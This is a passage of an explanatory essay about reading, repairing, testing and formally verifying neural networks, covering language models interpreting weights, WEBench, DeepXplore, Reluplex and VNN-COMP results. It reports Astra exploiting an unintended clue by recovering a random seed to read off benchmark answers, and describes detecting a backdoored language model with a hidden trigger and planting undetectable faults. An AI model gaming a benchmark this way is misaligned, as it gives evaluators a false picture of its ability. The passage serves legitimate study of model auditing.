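Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 to find out whether Claude had worked out what the outputs meant or had remembered CIFAR-10's usual order. The network classified pictures as accurately as before, since only the numbering had changed.

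| Output | What it now stood for | What it stands for in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | airplane | bird |
| 4 | automobile | deer |
| 5 | ship | dog |
| 7 | truck | horse |

Claude correctly grouped these four outputs together, but named them according to the usual order, calling the automobile a deer and the truck a horse. It then interpreted nine pairs of outputs this way and got them all wrong. If it had traced the calculation from the pixels to these outputs and recognised wheels or wings, the new numbering wouldn't have mattered.

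In the other control, Ahmed scrambled the numbers within each of the network's tables, which cut the network's accuracy from 82.36% to 7.78%. Claude correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, and its confidence that the dataset was CIFAR-10 fell to 45%. But it didn't detect the scrambling, and it still claimed that the weights suggested colour photographs.

One network sorts satellite pictures into six kinds of land with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as recognising animals. Claude found a feature that responds to dark green and raises the score of output 4, and concluded that output 4 was "frog". Ahmed checked the feature on real pictures and found that it does respond to green, and fires most on trees, which is what output 4 stands for. Claude also identified a strong link between two other outputs, but labelled them cat and dog when they were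 buildings and roads.

Claude's arithmetic was often impressive. One network had stopped training after three steps. Such networks contain a running average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step. Claude saw values near 0.729, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, and worked out that training had lasted about three steps. For networks trained on Japanese characters, it correctly concluded that the pictures were grey, even though the prompt mentioned colours, but it misidentified the dataset as MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. It also mistook a dataset of fast-food photographs for CIFAR-10.

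Claude noted the gap in one of its answers about CIFAR-10: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and used only one language model. He also points out that following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader. Claude reported that it had looked closely at the first and last layers and only sampled the middle ones, so the tests do not show what a reader with a calculator could find there.

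### When the answer is in the weights

A benchmark from Stanford gives the model such tools. In Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, the language model can write and run programs that analyse the weights. It may not train anything, and it may run a network at most 50 times. The benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks in which the model reads, writes, repairs or combines small networks. Each task has several instances, mostly with different networks. Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, or 83%, but its results depended heavily on what determines the right answer:

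| The answer depends on | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 | 0 |
| The weights and a stated statistical assumption | 256 | 15 |
| How the network treats real data that Astra never sees | 514 | 228 |

One task in the first row uses networks of about 20 units that contain six counters, and the goal is to find how many steps pass before each output starts to repeat. If an output depended on two counters that repeat every 7 and every 9 steps, the answer would be 63. In the benchmark, the answer can exceed 10 trillion, and Astra could run a network for only 1,024 steps at a time. Astra read each counter's period from the weights, used those periods to calculate when each output would repeat, and passed all 20 instances without running any of the networks.

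A program had written these networks' weights, and Astra passed every instance of that kind. Goworek and colleagues had a similar result with a Breakout network that Astra had written. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights aren't zero. Astra and Claude each translated the network into Python code, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tried. The code shows that the network predicts where the ball will land and ignores the bricks. Reading a network like this recovers instructions that its author had in mind, but nobody had such instructions in mind for a trained network.

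Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights. In the other two, Astra had to write a photo classifier itself, knowing only the class names. But learned weights alone don't explain the failures. Among instances with learned weights, Astra failed 31% when the answer depended on unseen data and only 6% when it didn't.

In one task, Astra had to name the shuffled outputs of a network that recognises 12 breeds of cat and dog. When it was given three of the names or none, it passed 2 of 12 instances. It tried to match breeds to outputs by the similarity of their weights, and mixing up two breeds that look alike was enough to fail.

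Astra passed four of five instances of an early version of this task, because the files contained an unintended clue. Training had left some of the random starting weights unchanged. On several tasks Astra used these to work out the seed of the random number generator, recreated all the starting weights and read off the answers. After the researchers removed the clue, it passed none of five.

### Repairing networks by editing weights

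A reader who understands a network should be able to fix it, much as the programmer fixed line 2 of the cheetah program. Some WEBench tasks test this with classifiers that were trained further on wrongly labelled photographs. Astra has to undo the damage without retraining. It passed 8 of the 27 instances where the damage involved two groups of look-alike breeds, and 12 of the 43 that involved three groups. In all 43 three-group instances, Astra judged the size of the repair by eye and never ran the repaired network to check it.

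In another task, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier so that two similar breeds became one class. It averaged the two breeds' weights, a reasonable idea that failed. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for its own breed, 2 for the look-alike and 7 for a third breed. The merged class scores the average, 6, so the third breed wins. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position would give a score of at least 10, because the layer's inputs are never negative. This rule worked on eight of ten networks, compared with none for Astra's layers. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told Astra that the inputs are never negative, it found the better rule itself.

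The best-known repair in the original study was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Takehi and colleagues let Astra analyse the model with Python and run it on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Astra found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with the repetition, and subtracted it from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of them. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1% because the edit reduced the repetition, not because the model learned any new mathematics. Astra could not produce a similar gain in Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

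A successful repair doesn't establish that the repairer has found the one faulty part. In Kundu's replication, Claude raised the same model's score to 58.1% with a completely different edit, which changed only how the model picks its next word. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering, a known method that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) replaced most of Astra's eight-hour search with a standard optimisation method that took minutes and changed an eighth as many weights.

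Edits can also do damage elsewhere. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, conclude from another set of tasks that language models still lack the precision for targeted repairs. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, describe a design without this problem. They let three language models choose how to store science facts, and all three chose a table with one fact per row. Someone can trace each wrong answer to a row, then read and correct it, and deleting a row changes about one answer in 3,530. But the best table got only 54.4% of the questions right, compared with 82.1% for an ordinary trained language model.

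### Where the meanings come from

The weights determine the whole computation, but these results suggest that what a pattern in it stands for also depends on pictures that the weights don't contain. Someone could label output 4 of the satellite network "frog" without changing any weights. The label would be wrong because people don't see frogs in the pictures that turn the output on.

Reading worked best when the prompt supplied meanings missing from the weights. The game prompts identified which inputs showed the agent and which showed obstacles. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 more help by naming every input and listing the four rules that the network was supposed to follow. Their networks, which have 433 to 4,801 weights, decide whether a physicist should look at a radiotherapy request. Without tools,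 Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of 3 weights per network.

That is probably the clearest case so far of someone reading a learned criterion, finding the error and correcting it, almost as in the hand-written program. Claude was much worse at recognising healthy networks, clearing only 2 of 5. It also found 1 of 3 hidden triggers, which are rare inputs that make a network break its rules. Nusrat and Nusrat could also write the rules as code, and testing each network against that code exposed every fault.

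Other successes are harder to explain in this way. Astra passed 69% of the WEBench instances that depend on unseen data. In some of them, it found some statistics about the training pictures in the network's weights, though the weights don't contain the pictures themselves. One task removes 3 to 7 of the 12 colour values in every 2 × 2 block of a photograph, and Astra has to adapt a classifier to the gaps without seeing a photograph. One layer of the classifier stores how much each of 96 filters varied over the training pictures. Astra turned these values into 96 equations, solved them to find how neighbouring colours usually vary together, and used the answer to fill in the missing values. It passed 49 of 50 instances.

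Results from newer models weaken the explanation further. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani took 30 instances from the tasks where Astra had done worst and gave them to seven other models. Astra had passed 13 of them (43%), while its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29 (97%). On the 15 instances that depend on unseen photographs, the number of passes rose from 1 to 14. Some of the gain comes from the choice of instances, because a model tested on another model's worst results will usually look better by comparison. Still, luck can't explain most of a rise from 1 to 14. Astra 6.2 couldn't see the photographs either, so their absence can't have been what stopped Astra in most of these cases.

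A reader therefore needs something from outside the weights, such as labels, rules or its own knowledge of how the world looks, though it can sometimes do without the pictures. Language models have a great deal of such knowledge, and it led Claude from a green feature to a frog. Better tracing through the middle layers might have led Claude to trees instead.

However, verbal knowledge may not be enough to build a network for every criterion. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits without seeing any examples. It designed detectors for strokes and loops, and its networks classified 49.6% of digits correctly on average. Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and training a network of the same size gets 96.7%. Astra's networks recognised at most 23% of real 9s, even though Astra evidently contains general information about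 what a 9 looks like.

### The size of the networks

AlexNet has about 60 million weights, roughly 3,500 times as many as the game networks, 480 times as many as Ahmed's classifiers, and 150 times as many as the largest trained networks in WEBench, which have about 400,000. Kundu measured 2.63 tokens per weight in his most compact format with three decimal places, so AlexNet would fill about 158 million tokens. A language model would have to read it in pieces or write programs to analyse it. Nobody has yet shown that the results on small classifiers carry over to one of this size.

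A model's size alone doesn't rule out every kind of reading. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two language models of 190 million weights each as text files, without letting it run any code. One had learned from poisoned data to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared in its input. Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 attempts, mainly because the weights for a few very rare tokens had changed during training. It identified those tokens as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. When the poisoned data came only at the end of training, Astra picked the right model in 7 of 10 attempts, which could be luck. It never identified the keyword or its effect.

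## Searching for inputs that get the wrong label

People who can't read a network's criterion can still search for pictures that the network mislabels. Programmers likewise test ordinary software because reading code is not a reliable way to find its faults. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no failures remain, and proving that none remain requires an exact statement of what the network should do.

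### Faults in code that people can read

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no automatic checker can find the faults in every program. His theorem covers any property of a program's behavior, rather than its text, that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Suppose, for example, that someone had a perfect checker for whether a program squares its input. They could take any program a and any input i, and write a new program t:

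```
define t(n):
    run program a on input i
    return n × n
```

If a finishes on i, t returns the square of n; otherwise t never returns anything. Checking t would therefore show whether a finishes on i. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem doesn't stop people from proving that a particular program is correct. It also doesn't apply to an image classifier, which has a fixed size and always finishes running. In that respect, a classifier is easier to check than a program, because someone with unlimited time could run it on every possible picture.

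In practice, programmers also overlook faults that a better reader could find. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. In October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in its source code, which anyone can read. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches…* (2026) reports that researchers had found the flaws in audits with AI models.

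Networks and programs differ more in what happens after someone finds a failure. A flaw in code is usually in a particular place, like line 2 of the cheetah program, which a patch can change. The patch may take a long time to arrive. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. But a maintainer who investigates a report can usually find the lines responsible. Khurshudov's sofa didn't show that any particular weight was at fault, and the remedy he considered was to collect more pictures and train again.

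### The number of possible pictures

A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, three per pixel, each with 256 possible values. That allows 256^196,608 pictures, or about 10^473,479. A computer that had tested 10^18 pictures a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^35. That is enough to try every combination of values for 14 of the numbers, or fewer than five pixels, with the rest of the picture unchanged.

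Testers therefore have to use samples. Suppose a tester runs a network on 50,000 random photographs without cheetahs, and it never labels one "cheetah". By a standard statistical rule, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 in 50,000, or 0.006%. But this limit applies only to photographs from the same source as the sample. A collection of photographs contains almost no images of static, so the test doesn't show how often the network would label static "cheetah".

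Testing a network can reveal the criterion it uses as well as the fact that it fails. In 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee by having it copy his driving for a few minutes at a time. The network seemed to drive well until it approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he found the cause only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. It had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, which is why it swerved at the bridge.

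On a road with grass on both sides, following the road and keeping between the strips of grass lead to the same steering, so more test drives on such roads would not have exposed the problem. Pomerleau needed a scene in which the two criteria lead to different steering, and he came across one by accident.

### Measuring what the tests have covered

Software testers can see what they haven't tried yet by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that run during the tests. If no test picture meets all three conditions in the cheetah program, line 4 never runs and a fault there stays hidden.

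This measure is useless for a network, which carries out the same multiplications and additions for every picture. For most of the networks that *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code. The paper proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The single inputs had a neuron coverage of less than 10%.

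Their program, DeepXplore, looks for inputs that raise neuron coverage and expose mistakes at the same time:

1. Start with a picture that several networks, trained separately for the same task, all label "car".
2. Compute how each pixel affects the networks' confidence in "car", and how it affects a unit that no test has activated so far.
3. Change the pixels to lower one network's confidence, keep the others' confidence high, and activate the unit.
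4. Repeat until the networks disagree.

The disagreement between networks takes the place of a specification. If one network still classifies the changed picture as "car" and another classifies it as "face", at least one must be wrong, and nobody has to label the picture to find the error. The user can also restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting.

Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 networks, averaging about one per second on an ordinary laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but when DeepXplore darkened the picture slightly, the network turned right, towards the guardrail. DeepXplore can't find mistakes that all the networks share, and networks often do share mistakes, as they did on many of the patterned fooling images.

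High neuron coverage also doesn't mean that the tests have been thorough. The two-unit network described earlier calculates h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), and outputs "yes" if h1 − 2·h2 is positive. The input (0.9, 0.8) turns both units on, so one test gives 100% coverage at a threshold of zero. The network correctly labels this bright pair "yes". But the test doesn't reveal that the network treats the two pixels differently and outputs "no" for (1, 0.1), which also turns on both units.

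Evidence from larger networks is also discouraging. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried several coverage measures on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?* and call them "largely a placebo" for revealing adversarial errors. If coverage were good at detecting errors, adding error-causing inputs to a test set should raise it much more than adding inputs with harmless noise, but the difference was only 0.32%. Using coverage to guide the search for new failures increased the yield by less than 5%. Coverage did usually rise, as it should, when the tests were more varied. This happened in 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and measure for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another.

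One of the newer measures, NLC, adds up how strongly the units in each layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that NLC isn't a coverage measure. Its values have no upper limit, so a tester can't tell how much is left to cover.

### When a search finds nothing

Searches that aim directly at a wrong label, such as the evolutionary search that produced the cheetah static, work better. But a failed search can be misleading. In 2014, the evolutionary search failed to find high-scoring static for most of AlexNet's labels, which could have suggested that those labels were safe. The longer search in 2025 found such static for most of them.

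*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of this problem. The annual competition compares verification tools, which are programs that try to prove properties of networks. The test, SoundnessBench, has 60 tasks, some with failures that its designers deliberately made hard to find by following slopes. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic tool that follows the slopes and then attempts a simple proof, found no failures. α,β-CROWN found failures in 45 tasks, and Vibecheck found them in 39. The developers of α,β-CROWN also designed the test, but Vibecheck's result confirms that most of the tasks contained failures that the basic search missed.

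Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a network can plant faults in it that no efficient test will reveal.

### Proving a property of a tiny network

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, including those that nobody has tried. The two-unit network is small enough to verify by hand. Take the property "if both pixels have a brightness of at least 0.7, the answer is yes". A verification tool looks for an input that breaks it:

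1. **State what would break the property.** This would be a pair x1 and x2, both between 0.7 and 1, with a score of zero or less.
2. **Bound each unit.** The sum for h1 is x1 + x2 − 1, which lies between 0.4 and 1, so h1 is always on. The sum for h2 is x1 − x2, which lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so h2 can be on or off, and its output is between 0 and 0.3.
3. **Bound the score.** The score is h1 − 2·h2, so it is at least 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2. This doesn't settle the question, because the bound is below zero.
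4. **Split into cases.** If h2 is off, the score is x1 + x2 − 1, which is at least 0.4. If h2 is on, the score is −x1 + 3·x2 − 1. Its lowest value is 0.1, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.7.

The score is positive in both cases, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many pairs in the set. Step 3 failed because it combined the lowest h1 with the highest h2, and no single input produces both. The lowest h1 requires both pixels to be 0.7, while the highest h2 requires x1 to be 1.

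The same steps can also find a failure. If the property only requires a brightness of at least 0.6, the case with h2 on allows a score as low as −0.2, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.6. Running the network on this pair gives h1 = 0.6 and h2 = 0.4, which confirms the score of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The answer is "no", so the tool returns (1, 0.6) as a counterexample.

The strongest current tools often avoid splitting by using better bounds. Instead of a fixed maximum for h2, they use a straight line that is never below it. For sums between −0.3 and 0.3, one such line is 0.5 × (x1 − x2) + 0.15. Putting this into the score gives

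score ≥ (x1 + x2 − 1) − 2 × (0.5 × (x1 − x2) + 0.15) = 2·x2 − 1.3

When x2 is at least 0.7, this is at least 0.1, which proves the original property without splitting into cases. The line preserves both units' dependence on x1, so x1 cancels out.

### Why large networks can be hard to verify

As with the list of if-then rules, each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within stated limits gives a ReLU network an output within stated limits. This means that probably no method can always avoid this kind of growth.

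The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can test this condition:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If a and b are 0 and c is 1, the sum in the inner brackets is 0 and y is 0. If at least one part of the condition holds, the sum is 1 or more and y is exactly 1. A last unit adds up the y values for all n conditions. The network can output n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for verifying every network would also solve every such puzzle. (A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

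This is a weaker obstacle than Rice's theorem. A verification tool with enough time will always get an answer, and the proof concerns the worst case. On real networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after their tool, Reluplex, had split about 10% of the units into cases, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others. Reluplex also postpones splitting by treating a unit's sum and its output as two separate numbers. It lets them be inconsistent at first and corrects them as it goes, splitting a unit only if it has had to correct it five times.

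### Advice for aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLU units and takes in five numbers, which describe the other aircraft's distance and direction and the speeds of both. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. These are some of the results:

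| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 4.6 days |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Both proved for all 42 | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | not given |
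| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

Earlier certification work tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but faults could remain in cases between those tested. The proofs in the table rule out such faults for the stated properties, unless rounding errors in Reluplex's arithmetic made a proof invalid.

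The counterexample showed the developers an exact input on which the network was wrong, but it did not identify a faulty weight they could correct. Katz and colleagues write that retraining will address the error.

Another property failed because the property itself was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly prefer to repeat their previous advice. A verification tool can show that a network violates a property, but people still have to work out whether the network or the property is wrong.

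### Verification in 2026

Verification tools have improved enormously since 2017. The 2026 competition included the same 45 networks and ten properties, for a total of 186 tasks. Three tools solved every task within the limit of about two minutes each, including the five that Reluplex had left unfinished. Much larger networks are now also within reach. The table gives some results for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner:

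| Networks | Weights | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGGNet-16 has more than twice as many weights as AlexNet, so AlexNet's size alone wouldn't prevent a proof. The difficulty depends more on the type of network and the property being proved than on size. The small vision transformers were harder to verify than VGGNet-16, partly because they use more complicated operations than ReLU. The percentages aren't typical success rates, because several of these tests leave out the easy cases.

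The tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Running the network on a counterexample easily reveals whether it is wrong, but a wrong proof is harder to notice. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, but the tasks' designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have got nearly the same result. The organisers hope future tools will have to produce proofs that another program can check.

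For image classifiers, the usual property to check is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to a photograph and to every version of it in which no pixel value has changed by more than a small amount. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 pixel values, each from 0 to 255. If each value can stay the same or go up or down by one, a single proof covers up to 3^3,072 pictures, or about 10^1,466. That is far more than anyone could test, but only about one in every 10^5,932 possible pictures of that size. To a person, all the pictures covered by the proof look like the original photograph.

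Training a network so that such proofs succeed lowers its ordinary accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way had an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with around 95% for networks without this training. α,β-CROWN proved that the correct label would survive changes of up to two steps for 66% of the test photographs. A similar network had an accuracy of 57.2%, and the tool could prove robustness to changes of up to eight steps for only 35.5% of the photographs.

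### The missing definition of a cheetah

The property that would rule out the cheetah static is "only cheetahs are labelled cheetah". As a task for a verification tool, it would look like this:

```
find a picture x such that
  the network's top label for x is "cheetah"
  and x does not show a cheetah
```

The first condition is easy to write, because it only compares the "cheetah" score with the other 999. The second needs a formula that takes 196,608 pixel values and determines whether they show a cheetah. Nobody has such a formula, which is why people trained a network. Better verification tools wouldn't help, because they can't run without this formula.

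Even "static is never labelled cheetah" is hard to state in a form that the tools can use. They usually define a set of pictures by a lowest and highest value for each pixel. In static, any pixel can have any value, so ranges wide enough to include all static also include every photograph of a cheetah. Someone could prove that small changes to one particular image of static never produce the label "cheetah", but they would have to repeat the proof for every other image of static.

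The aircraft networks were easier to specify than image networks because each input already has a meaning. "The other aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles, but no range of pixel values means "the animal has spots". The developers also had a large table of correct advice that the networks were meant to replace. Nusrat and Nusrat's clinical networks had a similar advantage, since people could write the networks' rules as code and find every fault by testing.

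People can also specify how answers should relate to each other without knowing the right answer for any one input. One property in the competition is that a network's output never falls when a particular input rises. Another possible property is that two networks always agree. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave Astra 72 verification tasks, some of which were to check for such agreement, and it passed 47. Checking these properties can expose a fault, but two networks that always agree could still both be wrong, for example by labeling the same static a cheetah.

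Another approach uses a second network to supply the pictures. In one of the competition's tests, a generator network draws a view of the road from five numbers. One sets the distance to the car ahead, and the other four control the surroundings. The network being tested estimates the distance from the picture, and the property to prove is that its estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 such tasks. A proof of this kind covers realistic changes that would be hard to describe pixel by pixel. But it only covers pictures that the generator can draw, and it relies on the generator to put the car at the right distance. Even if someone proved that a network recognises every picture from a generator of cheetah pictures, that wouldn't show that it rejects everything else.

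### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

When people can neither find a failure nor prove that there isn't one, they may still be able to estimate how likely one is. The simplest way is to try random inputs and count the failures. But if a failure occurs once in a billion inputs, 65,536 tries will almost certainly produce none, and the estimate will be zero.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared better methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular next token when its input came from a known random source. The models had up to four layers. To get the true answers, they ran the models on about four billion inputs, while the methods could use only 65,536 runs.

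One family of methods, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a model gives a certain output only if three particular tokens all appear, and each appears independently in one input out of 1,000. The true probability of the output is one in a billion. If the tester changes the random source so that each token appears half the time, the output occurs in one run out of eight. Each of these runs is weighted by (0.001 ÷ 0.5)³, or 8 billionths, because the original source would have produced it that much less often. The average over all runs is 1/8 × 8 billionths, or one billionth, which matches the true probability.

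The other family of methods extrapolates from numbers inside the model. Suppose a token's score is usually about 6 below the highest score, and the gap varies from input to input in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The token gets the highest score only when the gap is 6 standard deviations smaller than usual, which happens for about one in a billion inputs. The tester can calculate this rate without seeing such an input, but the result depends on the bell curve being accurate far from the inputs the tester has seen.

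In these tests, importance sampling and extrapolation were both more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate. Like any search, though, importance sampling can miss a trigger. If the output has a second trigger that the changed source rarely produces, the estimate will probably leave it out. Extrapolation doesn't need to find a trigger, so it could in principle give a warning where a search fails.

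Jones and colleagues later applied a similar idea to larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each of many questions, they estimated the probability that a model would respond harmfully. The highest of these probabilities grew in a regular way as they added questions, so they could predict how high it would be with up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

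These methods need a description of where the inputs come from, which is often easier to write than a definition of the right answer. Nobody can define a cheetah in pixels, but random static can be defined exactly as an image in which each pixel is equally likely to take any value, independently of the others. Researchers could therefore try to estimate how often a network labels random static "cheetah" with 99% confidence. A tiny probability would mean that this rarely happens by chance, but it wouldn't rule out finding such static by searching, which is how the cheetah image was found.
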